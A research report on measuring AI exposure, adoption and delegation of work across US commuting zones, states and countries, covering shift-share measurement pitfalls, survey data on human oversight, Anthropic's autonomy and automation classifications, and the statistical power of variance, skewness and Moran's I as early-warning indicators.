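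Two sets of ratings are especially common. Felten and co-authors (2021) asked people how closely ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, relate to 52 human abilities. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities that relate closely to those applications. Eloundou and co-authors (2023) instead had human judges and GPT-4 rate whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In one version of their score, a task counts fully if the model can do this alone and half if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three count fully and four count half, scores 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

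Acemoglu and Restrepo counted machines that firms had bought, at least in Europe, whereas the AI ratings are only judgements about what software could do.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measures "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude's usage logs. This share is far lower than the theoretical ratings imply. If the logs contained only two of the ten tasks in the example, observed exposure would be 0.2 rather than 0.5. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but saw signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

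When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026, the share of their tasks that they thought AI could do alone was typically higher than their occupation's observed exposure and lower than its theoretical exposure. Occupations that ranked high on one of these three measures tended to rank high on the other two. The survey mainly reached people who use AI a lot, which may explain why their estimates exceeded observed exposure.

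Anthropic calculates observed exposure for each occupation, so bookkeepers in Detroit and Boise get the same number even if only those in Detroit use Claude. A commuting zone's score would depend on how many bookkeepers it has and on how bookkeepers elsewhere use Claude, so it would not be a direct observation of AI use in that zone.

### What researchers have mapped

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) studied AI and employment across US commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. They measured a zone's exposure by the growth of jobs in AI-related professions. To separate the effect of AI from other local causes, they predicted exposure from each industry's adoption of AI and local employment by industry, much as in the robot measure. Employment did worse in more exposed zones. In the journal version (2025), they report that the losses were worst for low-skill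 and production workers, while people at the top of the wage distribution and in scientific and technical jobs gained.

Huang (2024), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that employment fell more in commuting zones with more AI adoption from 2010 to 2021. Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, so they cover an earlier kind of AI that usually required specialists. Counting specialists would miss a firm like the hypothetical haulage broker Tarn Freight, which bought a ready-made chatbot.

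Counties are more numerous than commuting zones but less reliable as units. *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026) maps exposure to robotics across the contiguous United States, which has about 3,100 counties. In thinly populated counties, few industries have usable employment figures, so a single industry can determine the score, and the most extreme values come from small rural counties. This is a problem for measuring skewness, because a long tail of highly exposed places might consist mainly of counties with one large employer.

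The distribution is different when the study counts workers instead of counties. It puts 46 percent of workers in industries with low exposure to robotics, 37 percent in the middle group and 18 percent in the high group (figures are rounded). Schools and hospitals are large employers with low exposure, which explains much of the low group's size.

### Why 722 zones are not 722 separate observations

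Even a sample of 722 zones may not be large enough for some statistics, as the example with two industries shows. Exposure in both Zone A and Zone B equals 2 plus 10 times the share of car workers, and the same would be true of 720 further zones. However many zones an analyst added, the data would contain only one comparison, between places with more car making and places with more food processing.

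That comparison could easily mislead. If petrol prices rose while carmakers were installing robots, car sales might fall and every car-making zone would lose jobs. The analyst would see employment fall in line with exposure across hundreds of zones, and might blame the robots. The errors are correlated because whatever the analysis leaves out affects similar zones in the same way.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how serious this can be. Economists use "shift-share" for measures that combine national changes with local shares. The researchers drew a random shock for each of 396 manufacturing industries, then used real employment shares to turn the shocks into exposure scores for the 722 zones. They tested whether these scores could explain actual changes in employment and wages between 2000 and 2007, and repeated the exercise 30,000 times. Because the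 shocks were random, a sound test at the 5 percent level should have found an effect about 5 percent of the time, but a common test found one up to 55 percent of the time.

Allowing for correlation between zones in the same state reduced the worst figure only to 45 percent. Zones with similar industries can respond to the same events even if they are a thousand miles apart.

Something other than AI may have raised the risk of unemployment in the jobs most exposed to it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that this risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. If that trend continued, commuting zones with many exposed jobs would have had rising unemployment after the release even if nobody had lost a job to AI.

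Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, explain how many independent shocks such data contain. They prove that a regression across zones gives exactly the same estimate as a suitably weighted regression across industries, so the number of industries matters more than the number of zones. Large industries count for more, which lowers the effective number:

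effective number of shocks = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared industry weights)

Ten industries of equal size give 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1²) = 10. If one industry has 70 percent of employment and the other nine share the rest equally, the result is 2.

Borusyak and colleagues applied the formula to a well-known study of how Chinese imports affected the 722 zones over two periods. The study had 1,444 observations of zones however the industries were counted. The effective number was 3.5 when services counted as one large industry that the imports did not affect, and 191.6 without services. Treating related industries as a single group reduced the second figure to 58.4.

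*Robots and Jobs* uses data on just 19 industries. Its estimated effect on employment is more than seven times the standard error, which normally leaves little doubt that the effect differs from zero. Adão and colleagues found that standard errors of the same type were on average 46 percent too low in an exercise with randomly generated industry shocks. If the standard error in *Robots and Jobs* were too low by the same proportion, the estimate would still be about four standard errors from zero.

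But with so few industries, even the corrected methods are unreliable. Ferman (2026), in *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations*, tried them with random shocks on the robot study and on a study of Brazilian trade with 20 industries. Tests that should find false effects about 5 percent of the time found them up to 54.7 percent of the time. The corrected methods performed well on the study of Chinese imports, which has 395 industries. The older method, which allows for correlation within states, looked better for the robot study in some of Ferman's checks, but those checks often miss a serious problem when there are few industries.

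*Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) notes that the correlation would not matter if the technology under study were the only thing affecting places through their mix of industries. That is hard to believe for AI, since interest rates, remote work and government budgets also affect some kinds of work more than others.

AI measures use ratings for hundreds of occupations, compared with 19 industries, but the effective number of separate shocks could be far smaller than the number of occupations. Many office jobs involve similar tasks, so their ratings are similar and a better language model probably raises them together. Dividing the country into smaller places would not help, because, as *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) points out, few shocks provide few real comparisons, however many units a researcher observes.

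This matters for early warning even if an analyst uses actual adoption instead of exposure. If variance across zones rises, a test that treats the zones as independent would understate the role of chance, because a single event in finance could affect every zone with many banks. Grouping zones with similar jobs would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

### Why exposure cannot show a shock and a recovery

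If every freight broker in a zone briefly let AI set prices, as Tarn did, the zone's measured exposure would stay the same. The measure uses fixed employment shares, and events in one zone would not change the national rating for brokers' work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo fixed the shares to keep temporary changes in local employment out of their measure. An industry that had shrunk for a few years might recover for reasons unrelated to robots, and this could distort an estimate of the robots' effect. But an analyst looking for slow recovery needs to see those temporary changes.

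Updating the ratings makes exposure change over time, but those changes don't show how the zones themselves are changing. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) revises its occupational scores for each generation of AI, from chatbots to reasoning models and agents. Suppose a new model raises the rating for clerical work by 0.2. Exposure would rise by 0.06 in a zone where 30 percent of workers are clerks and by 0.02 where 10 percent are. If the rating later fell back, both zones would return to their old scores at the same time. An analyst who calculated a persistence coefficient for each zone would therefore learn only how long the rating stayed high.

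As with Europe's adoption rates, equal proportional growth raises the variance. If the adjusted growth in robots doubled in both industries in the car and food example, the zones' scores would rise from 5 and 3 to 10 and 6. The variance would quadruple, even if neither zone had bought a robot.

Spatial correlation in exposure mostly reflects where industries are located. Of the ten zones with the highest exposure to robots, seven are in Michigan and two are in neighbouring Ohio. A measure such as Moran's I would be high because carmakers and their suppliers have clustered in this area for a century, and it would be equally high if no Michigan factory had ever influenced another's decision to automate. If exposure ratings rose for a type of work that is spread more evenly across the country, spatial correlation could fall without any change in how places influence each other.

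Measures of exposure don't capture how regions influence each other. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists commuting, migration and supply chains as ways in which a technology shock in one region could affect its neighbours. These links are a source of bias in a study of exposure, but they are part of what spatial correlation should detect for early warning, so an analyst needs data on what each region actually does.

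Updating the employment shares every year would make each zone's exposure measure vary somewhat over time. But a zone's share of clerks can fall because a call centre closed or a hospital opened, even if local AI use hasn't changed, and the mix of jobs usually changes more slowly than firms' decisions about software. The local counts of AI-related jobs that Bonfiglioli and colleagues used could rise and fall within a zone, but they cover specialists rather than ordinary users.

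### Sorting places and adjusting for their jobs

Exposure is more useful for deciding which places to compare. An analyst could divide zones or states into groups with high, medium and low exposure, then calculate the variance of actual AI use within each group. This would remove some of the lasting differences between places such as a city full of insurance offices and a farming area. Highly exposed places would also be sensible candidates for "sentinel" units.

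The ratings are also better suited to sorting places into broad groups than to giving exact scores. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimates AI exposure for 141 countries and finds that several occupational ratings rank them in much the same order. Every version uses the same national employment figures, however, which makes the agreement less impressive. The ratings also assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. Anthropic's survey casts doubt on this assumption. Exposure scores tend to be higher for rich countries, but the share of tasks that Claude users there said AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

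The groups used to measure exposure have to suit the technology. Robots mainly affected routine manual and assembly work, while the workers most exposed to AI in Anthropic's study are more likely to be female, highly educated and well paid. A list of places at risk from robots would therefore be a poor guide to where AI will spread. Even a suitable list only indicates the potential for adoption. In the European regions that Buarque and colleagues studied, exposure was far more widespread than adoption by firms.

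Once an analyst has formed groups by exposure, data on changes over time have to come from a separate source. For example, California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) attaches AI exposure scores to new claims for unemployment benefits and compares more and less exposed groups before and after ChatGPT's release. Job loss is a late and indirect sign of delegation, but an analyst could sort survey answers or usage records in the same way.

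Exposure can also help adjust AI-use figures for the local mix of jobs. Suppose that nationally 50 percent of office workers and 20 percent of other workers use AI. In State A, 60 percent of workers have office jobs, so its expected rate is (0.6 × 50) + (0.4 × 20) = 38 percent. In State B, 30 percent have office jobs, so its expected rate is 29 percent. If the actual rates are 40 percent in A and 34 percent in B, A is six points ahead before the adjustment, but B is ahead after it, because B is five points above its expected rate and A is only two points above. The same calculation works with exposure ratings if the analyst first estimates the usual rate of AI use at each level of exposure.

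Variance and spatial correlation are easier to interpret in these adjusted figures because the adjustment removes much of the difference due to industry and occupation. But an error in the national rates would affect similar places together. If 55 percent of office workers really used AI, A's expected rate would rise by 3 points and B's by 1.5. Using the too-low national rate would make every state with many office workers appear to use more AI than its jobs predict. If those states were neighbours, the error would look like influence between them.

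Fixed employment shares are an advantage here because AI itself can change current shares. Suppose AI replaced some of State A's office workers, reducing their share of its workforce from 60 to 50 percent. With current shares, A's expected rate would fall from 38 to 35 percent. A would then appear further above its expected rate, even if the proportion of its workers using AI had not changed. Shares from before ChatGPT's release avoid this problem, but they become less accurate as local economies change for other reasons.

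## Which sources measure delegation and not only use?

Exposure scores describe the jobs in a place, and most adoption figures record only whether anyone uses AI. Delegation is harder to measure because it has several parts, and a firm can change one without changing the others. When the manager of Tarn Freight, the hypothetical haulage broker, let an AI system quote prices in April, a statistician could have asked her four questions:

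- Who chooses the action? The AI system set each price. In January it had only drafted emails, and the clerks decided what to send.
- Does a person check it? Nobody saw a quote before the customer did.
- How much work has the firm handed over? It handed over all of its pricing but none of its scheduling or invoicing.
- Could people take the work back? They could, and in July they did, because the staff who used to set prices still worked there.

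The last question matters most for the kind of irreversible loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. Each existing source covers one or two of these questions, and different sources rarely cover the same firms or places.

### What American firms told the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau asks only whether a business uses AI in the core question of BTOS, its fortnightly business survey. In a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, it also asked about AI use in 15 functions, such as finance, customer service and marketing, and whether the business had trained staff, adjusted workflows or invested in new technology because of AI. Businesses could also report that AI had augmented, replaced or created tasks, in any combination.

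Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used it, 57 percent did so in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to augment tasks. Two percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

These answers limit how many firms could have replaced much work. If 66 percent of users only augment tasks, at most 34 percent can have replaced any. Bonney and colleagues report that 71 percent of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Therefore, at most 10 percent of users, or roughly 2 percent of all firms, had replaced more than a few tasks.

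However, "augment" is weak evidence of who makes decisions or checks the work. If Tarn's clerks sent AI drafts without reading them, the manager could still say that AI augmented their work, and she might not know the drafts went unread. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some of those workers were at firms that had not formally adopted AI.

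The number of functions in which a firm uses AI is the supplement's closest measure of how much work the firm has handed over. It is crude, because a firm that used AI to tidy up prose in ten departments would score higher than Tarn, which handed over one function completely. It still seems informative, because firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in adapting to it, were more likely to report job cuts. Bonney and colleagues found no such link for workers' own use of AI after controlling for the number of functions and the investment.

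Job cuts are a late sign of delegation. The Next Web (2026) reports official figures from June 2026 showing that 4 percent of British businesses that use AI say it has reduced their headcount. Tarn would not have been among them in April, since it handed over its pricing without dismissing anyone.

The Bureau ran an earlier supplement in the winter of 2023–24, but the two supplements differ too much to show a trend. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, one asked about a broader set of AI technologies and the other about a broader set of business functions.

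### Whether anyone checks

The British government's survey asks businesses that use AI how much human oversight they apply to its outputs or decisions. In the first wave, published as *AI Adoption Research*, 84 percent of these businesses reported at least some input or checking, so at most 16 percent applied no oversight. Since 16 percent of all businesses used AI at the time, those without oversight made up no more than 2.6 percent of all businesses.

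The second wave, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, again covers human oversight. It also covers how important AI tools are to a business, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring reliance. Adoption had doubled to 32 percent by then. If 16 percent of the businesses using AI still used it unchecked, the share of all businesses doing so would have doubled too, to about 5 percent, so an analyst should calculate both shares.

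A manager's answer about oversight may describe the firm's policy better than its practice. "Some checking" could mean that a clerk reads every quote or glances at one in fifty.

Conversation records show more directly what people do with AI answers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from late April and early May 2026, through Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers. Claude classified what users did with its answers. People used the answers without modification in 21 percent of conversations about trivial, easily reversed tasks and in 13 percent of those about high-stakes tasks. The true figures are probably lower, because people can edit a text after they leave the chat.

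Checking did not consistently increase with the stakes. Users substantially reworked the answer in 60 percent of conversations about consequential tasks (those that affect other people or are hard to undo), but in only 52 percent at the high-stakes level above that. In high-stakes conversations, they more often asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most.

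People can also supervise an AI system without approving each step. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval about 20 percent of the time, and experienced users do so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Tracking only approvals or only interruptions would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether supervision declines with experience.

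### Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

Anthropic's longest-running measure of delegation sorts conversations into five interaction types, which it groups into automation and augmentation. In a directive conversation, for example, users "give Claude a task and it completes it with minimal back-and-forth". The examples below use an imaginary clerk at Tarn dealing with a late delivery.

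| Interaction type | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The clerk asks for an apology email and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The clerk asks for the email, then for a more casual version |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The clerk and Claude work through several drafts together |
| Validation | Augmentation | The clerk writes the email and asks for comments |
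| Learning | Augmentation | The clerk asks how penalties for late delivery work |

The line between a feedback loop and task iteration is thin, yet it divides automation from augmentation.

Anthropic's figures for Claude.ai start with a sample from January 2025. Subtracting the directive share from the automation share gives the share of feedback loops.

| Sample | Directive | Feedback loop | All automation | All augmentation |
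|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |

The marketing news site PPC Land reports an augmentation share of 53 percent for February 2026. This is the last comparable figure because Anthropic has since combined chat with Cowork.

Businesses that use Claude through the API automate much more than Claude.ai users, as Anthropic first reported in September 2025. That November, 64 percent of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai, and about three quarters counted as automation. Part of the gap may arise because each API record contains only one request and one response, so it can't show much back-and-forth even where there was some.

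### Why the directive share rose and then fell

The directive share rose by 12 points in seven months, then fell by 7 points in the next three. Analysts hope to find a shock and partial recovery like this in such data, which is a reason to check whether people really changed how they worked.

A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the decline, because Anthropic found that the shift towards augmentation occurred across many kinds of work. The shift came mainly from task iteration, and less from people asking Claude to explain things, so students returning after the summer probably weren't the main cause either.

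New features are a more plausible explanation. Between August and November, Claude.ai gained file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which customise it for particular workflows. Anthropic suggests that these features encouraged more collaboration. Someone who used to copy a block of text and leave might now stay to revise a finished document.

Anthropic also changed the classifier, using Claude Sonnet 4 for the August conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the November ones. It says that different models can classify conversations differently, although the effects tend to be modest. Directive use fell by 7 points but automation overall fell by only 4, so the share of feedback loops rose by about 3 points. A classifier slightly more likely to detect follow-up requests would produce this pattern in every occupation at once, and so would a product that prompted more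 of those requests.

Outside researchers have found that Claude's labels depend heavily on the classifier's instructions. When Shao and colleagues first compared Claude's labels with their own, on ten public conversations for each question, the labels matched 56 percent of the time. They rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched on those same conversations, so the final agreement doesn't show how well the instructions work on new ones. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where nobody could read the conversations to find the mistakes.

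Directive use probably rose over 2025, since the November share was still 5 percentage points above January's and Anthropic expects the classifier's effects to be small. It is unclear how much of the August peak was real.

The measured automation share can fall while work moves to a more automated product. Anthropic found that automation in its API traffic fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, although coding work was moving from Claude.ai into more automated API workflows. Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies workflows, which seems right.

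### Who makes the decisions

A user can fully automate a task with an AI system and still leave it little to decide. In Anthropic's example, Claude translates a paragraph into French without help but has little choice about the result. To measure this difference, Anthropic introduced an autonomy score. Claude rates how much decision-making the user has left to it, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average on Claude.ai in November 2025 was around 3.5.

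The autonomy score and the automation share often give conflicting results, so they are not interchangeable measures of delegation. API requests are more automated than Claude.ai conversations but have lower autonomy scores. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose even though the automation share fell slightly as augmentation edged up.

Shao and colleagues used a five-level scale of human agency, which runs from AI acting alone or with minimal human input to a human in complete control. They placed 72 percent of conversations at the fourth level, where a human leads and AI assists, and only 18.2 percent at the bottom two. Five months earlier, Anthropic had classed 45 percent of conversations on the same website as automation. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, because a clerk who specifies an email carefully and accepts the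 first draft has automated the writing but arguably still led the work.

Levels on this scale vary widely with the kind of work. AI acted largely alone in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations, but in only 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance. Almost every kind of task had conversations at all levels, so a list of tasks cannot replace a measure of control.

A more direct approach is to list the decisions in a session and record who made each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work is finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single figure for all decisions would not show this difference. The study leaves out sessions that run without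 a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably the ones where people delegate most.

It also measured how much Claude did after each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and a typical expert's to about 12. Experts, who were best able to judge the result, therefore handed over the most work at a time, so a rise in delegated work doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control. Complete handovers may still be uncommon even among heavy users. Most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work.

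### How a change in products can look like delegation

When Anthropic compared autonomy scores across its products in June 2026, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to make different things. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, remained when Anthropic compared the same kinds of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

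Claude Code sessions also run on more capable models. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Claude Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

This creates a problem for anyone who tracks an average across products. Suppose that in Ohio every chat scores 3 and every Cowork session scores 4. In June, 500 people who had been using a rival company's agent switch to Cowork and give it the same work in the same way. Each has one session. (All these numbers are invented.)

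| | Chats (score 3) | Cowork sessions (score 4) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 900 | 100 | 3.1 |
| June | 900 | 600 | 3.4 |

Ohio's average rises by 0.3 points although nobody there delegates any more than before.

One remedy is to hold the mix of products at its May level. The June average is then (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 4) = 3.1, and the false rise disappears. But this correction would also hide a real rise. If 400 of Ohio's existing chat users had moved to Cowork and begun to hand over whole jobs, the corrected average would still be 3.1. Analysts would need to follow the same people over time to tell the two cases apart. Outsiders can't even hold the mix fixed, because Anthropic publishes chat and Cowork as one figure.

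Changes in who uses a product have a similar effect. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to give directive instructions than newer users. A wave of sign-ups would therefore raise the directive share even if no existing user changed their habits.

### Whether people could take the work back

No source measures delegation well. The nearest is another of Anthropic's classifications, in which Claude judges from the transcript whether the user could have done the task alone. In November 2025 it judged that users could have done so in 96 percent of requests about managing everyday life and 82 percent of those about software development. The average across all tasks was slightly lower in February than in November. A long decline among people doing the same tasks would be worrying, because the models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Park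 and colleagues both depend on people losing skills they stop using. But a decline could just as well mean that people were trying harder tasks because AI had improved.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey of users, 68 percent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that such self-assessments cannot rule out that users are losing skills.

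Shao and colleagues include irreversibility in their measure of stakes. Of the conversations they could assess, 44 percent concerned consequential tasks and 12 percent high-stakes ones. However, their measure describes the task, not the firm's reliance on AI. A signed contract is hard to undo whether a lawyer or an AI system drafted it, and a firm that has lost the ability to write its own routine emails would count as doing trivial, reversible work. A business survey could ask how long the firm would need to resume a task without AI, and whether anyone who used to do it still works there.

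### Which places the figures cover

| Measure | What it captures | Places covered | Rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census AI supplement | Functions using AI, tasks replaced | US states and large metropolitan areas | 2, with different questions |
| UK government survey | Human oversight | The UK | 2 |
| Anthropic's interaction types | Amount of back-and-forth | Countries and US states | At most 5 by place |
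| Anthropic's autonomy score | Who chooses | Countries and US states | At most 4 by place |
| Shao and colleagues' study | Who leads, use of unmodified output | 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations | 1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code study | Who plans and who executes | None | 1, pooled over seven months |

Only Anthropic's interaction types and autonomy scores cover many places more than once. One comparison in its January 2026 report covered 117 countries, 49 US states and the District of Columbia. It left out Wyoming, where much of the traffic was abusive.

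Across those countries, people delegate less to Claude where they use it more. A smaller share of their conversations is automated, and they leave it fewer decisions. Among US states, use and delegation are not significantly related. Anthropic's usage index, the AUI, is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of delegation.

The automated share alone can also mislead. Suppose one country has an AUI of 2 and automates 40 percent of its conversations, while another has an AUI of 0.5 and automates 50 percent. The second looks more inclined to delegate, but the first has more than three times as many automated conversations per working-age person (2 × 0.4 = 0.8, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The product of AUI and automated share is therefore the better measure of how much work a society has handed over.

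Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 19 countries. Where governments scored higher on an index of AI readiness, users were less likely to accept Claude's output as given and more likely to ask for explanations. Their data exclude Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to the appendix to Anthropic's account of the pilot. They would therefore probably miss Tarn's automated pricing, as Anthropic's own geographic figures would.

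## Are there enough units, measured precisely enough, for variance, skewness and spatial correlation?

An analyst can already calculate variance, skewness and spatial correlation from the published figures on AI use, but changes in these statistics are informative only if the figures cover enough places and are precise enough. The figures for American states are noisy. Those for EU countries are much more precise, but there are only 27 countries.

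### The three formulas

Let n be the number of units, xᵢ the figure for unit i (such as the percentage of Ohio's firms that use AI) and x̄ the average of the figures. Σ means the sum over all units.

variance = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1)

The variance formula squares each unit's distance from the average, so a unit ten points away counts a hundred times as much as a unit one point away. If the figures are percentages, the variance is in squared percentage points, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in ordinary percentage points.

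skewness = [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³ ÷ n] ÷ [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ n]^(3/2)

Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so skewness is positive when a few units lie far above the average. The division makes skewness a measure of shape alone, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

Moran's I = (n ÷ W) × ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not, and W is the sum of all the weights. The product of two neighbours' differences from the average is positive when both are above the average or both are below it. If four regions in a row have adoption rates of 10, 10, 30 and 30 percent, Moran's I is 0.33. If the order is 10, 30, 10, 30, it is −1, although the variance and skewness are the same. When there is no spatial correlation, the expected value of Moran's I is −1 ÷ (n − 1) (*Measuring the spatial balance of a sample*, 2017), or about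 −0.02 for 50 states.

Variance, skewness and spatial correlation can all be tried on state adoption rates. *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*, from the loan-comparison website LendingTree, lists rates for 48 states from the BTOS results of 7 May 2026. They range from 9.3 percent in Vermont to 33.5 percent in Delaware, with an average of 19.1 percent. The variance is 19.9 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Skewness is 0.64, but it would be 0.12 without Delaware.

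Moran's I is 0.06 across the states other than Alaska and Hawaii, counting states as neighbours if they share a border. Chance alone would typically move it by about 0.1, so this result is not evidence that neighbouring states resemble each other.

### How much of the variation between states is sampling error?

Each published rate yᵢ is the true rate xᵢ plus a sampling error eᵢ. A state's squared distance from the average is therefore

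(yᵢ − ȳ)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(eᵢ − ē) + (eᵢ − ē)²

The middle term averages out to zero if the errors have nothing to do with the true rates. After adding up over all states and dividing by n − 1, the last term has an expected value equal to the average of the squared standard errors. If sᵢ is the standard error for state i, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (Σsᵢ² ÷ n)

An analyst can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance.

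The Census Bureau calculates standard errors for all its estimates and recommends that users take them into account, but LendingTree's table leaves them out. The number of replies allows a rough estimate of them. The figures below are illustrative and assume simple random samples and 20 percent adoption in every state.

| Assumed replies per state | Standard error | Average sampling variance | Estimated true variance |
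|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in every state | 1.6 points | 2.7 | 17.2 |
| 375 in every state | 2.1 points | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| 650 in half the states, 100 in the rest | 1.6 and 4.0 points | 9.2 | 10.7 |

A BTOS wave has about 19,500 replies, an average of 375 for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The bottom row keeps that average but splits the replies unevenly, which is more realistic because small states supply far fewer replies than large ones. The uneven split more than doubles the average sampling variance, because the small states gain more error than the large ones lose. Under that assumption, sampling error makes up nearly half of the variance between states.

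Figures for North Carolina suggest how much a single wave can overstate the gap between a state and the country. The North Carolina Department of Commerce pooled all six panels from the winter of 2025–26 and put the state's adoption rate 1.0 percentage point above the national rate. In the single wave that LendingTree used, the gap was 2.5 points. The gap may have widened by the spring, but the 1.5-point difference between the two estimates is within the error of one wave.

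The correction matters even more for trends, because sampling error in BTOS has grown. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) used about 164,500 replies from six panels in the winter of 2023–24, when around 5 percent of firms used AI. Two winters later, Bonney and colleagues had about 117,000 replies, and adoption was 18 percent. For a state with an average number of replies, the sampling variance in one wave rose from about 0.9 to 3.9 squared points. Some of that increase comes from having fewer replies, but most of it comes from the rise in adoption, because sampling variance is larger at 18 percent than at 5 percent. An analyst who compared uncorrected variances would mistake the increase for growing differences between states.

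Subtracting the sampling variance removes this bias but not the noise. Pooling six successive waves reduces the noise by cutting the average sampling variance to a sixth (from 9.2 to about 1.5 in the uneven example), but it leaves only one reading every 12 weeks.

### What the same errors do to skewness and Moran's I

Independent sampling errors pull Moran's I towards zero. They add to the variance in the bottom of the formula, but not to the top, because one state's error is unrelated to its neighbour's. Roughly,

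observed I = true I × (true variance ÷ observed variance)

In the uneven example, the last fraction is 10.7 ÷ 19.9, or 0.54, so a true spatial correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.22, or as 0.15 if replies fell by half. A drop in survey response could therefore hide a real rise in spatial correlation. Dividing the observed 0.06 by 0.54 gives a corrected value of about 0.11, but it magnifies the uncertainty by the same factor, so the result is still indistinguishable from zero.

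Chance variation in small states' rates can also distort the measured spatial correlation. New Hampshire, at 27.8 percent, has the third-highest rate in the table, and its neighbour Vermont has the lowest. If the two did not share a border, Moran's I would be 0.11 instead of 0.06. Neither state has many businesses, so much of the gap between their rates could be chance.

Epidemiologists can adjust for units of unequal size. *Spatio-temporal analysis of small-area intestinal parasites infections in Ghana* divides each district's distance from the average by the spread expected for a district of its size. A small district then has to be further from the average to count as unusual. The same adjustment would reduce Vermont's influence, but it cannot recover information that the survey did not collect.

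The errors affect skewness more than Moran's I. If they are symmetrical, they multiply skewness by the same fraction raised to the power 3/2, so a true skewness of 1 would appear here as about 0.4. Individual states can still inflate the measured skewness, as Delaware does. Some of Delaware's lead is probably real, since it was also among the leading states in the winter of 2023–24.

### How large a change could be detected?

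Suppose that an analyst compares the variance in two waves. Even if nothing has changed, chance will make one larger than the other. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the larger variance must exceed the smaller by a factor of roughly

e^(1.96 × √(4 ÷ (n − 1)))

where e is about 2.718. The next table gives the exact factors for variance and approximate thresholds for the other two indicators. The Moran's I column assumes that each unit has four neighbours and that there is no real spatial correlation to begin with.

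| Units | Significant rise in variance | Rise detected four times in five | Significant change in skewness | Significant change in Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | 2.2-fold | 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 51 states (with the District of Columbia) | 1.75-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| 378 industries within countries | 1.22-fold | 1.33-fold | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 722 commuting zones | 1.16-fold | 1.23-fold | 0.25 | 0.07 |

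If the true rise only just reaches the significance threshold, a test will miss it about half the time, because chance will push the observed ratio below the threshold. A warning system needs to be more reliable than that, so the table includes the larger rise that a test would detect four times in five.

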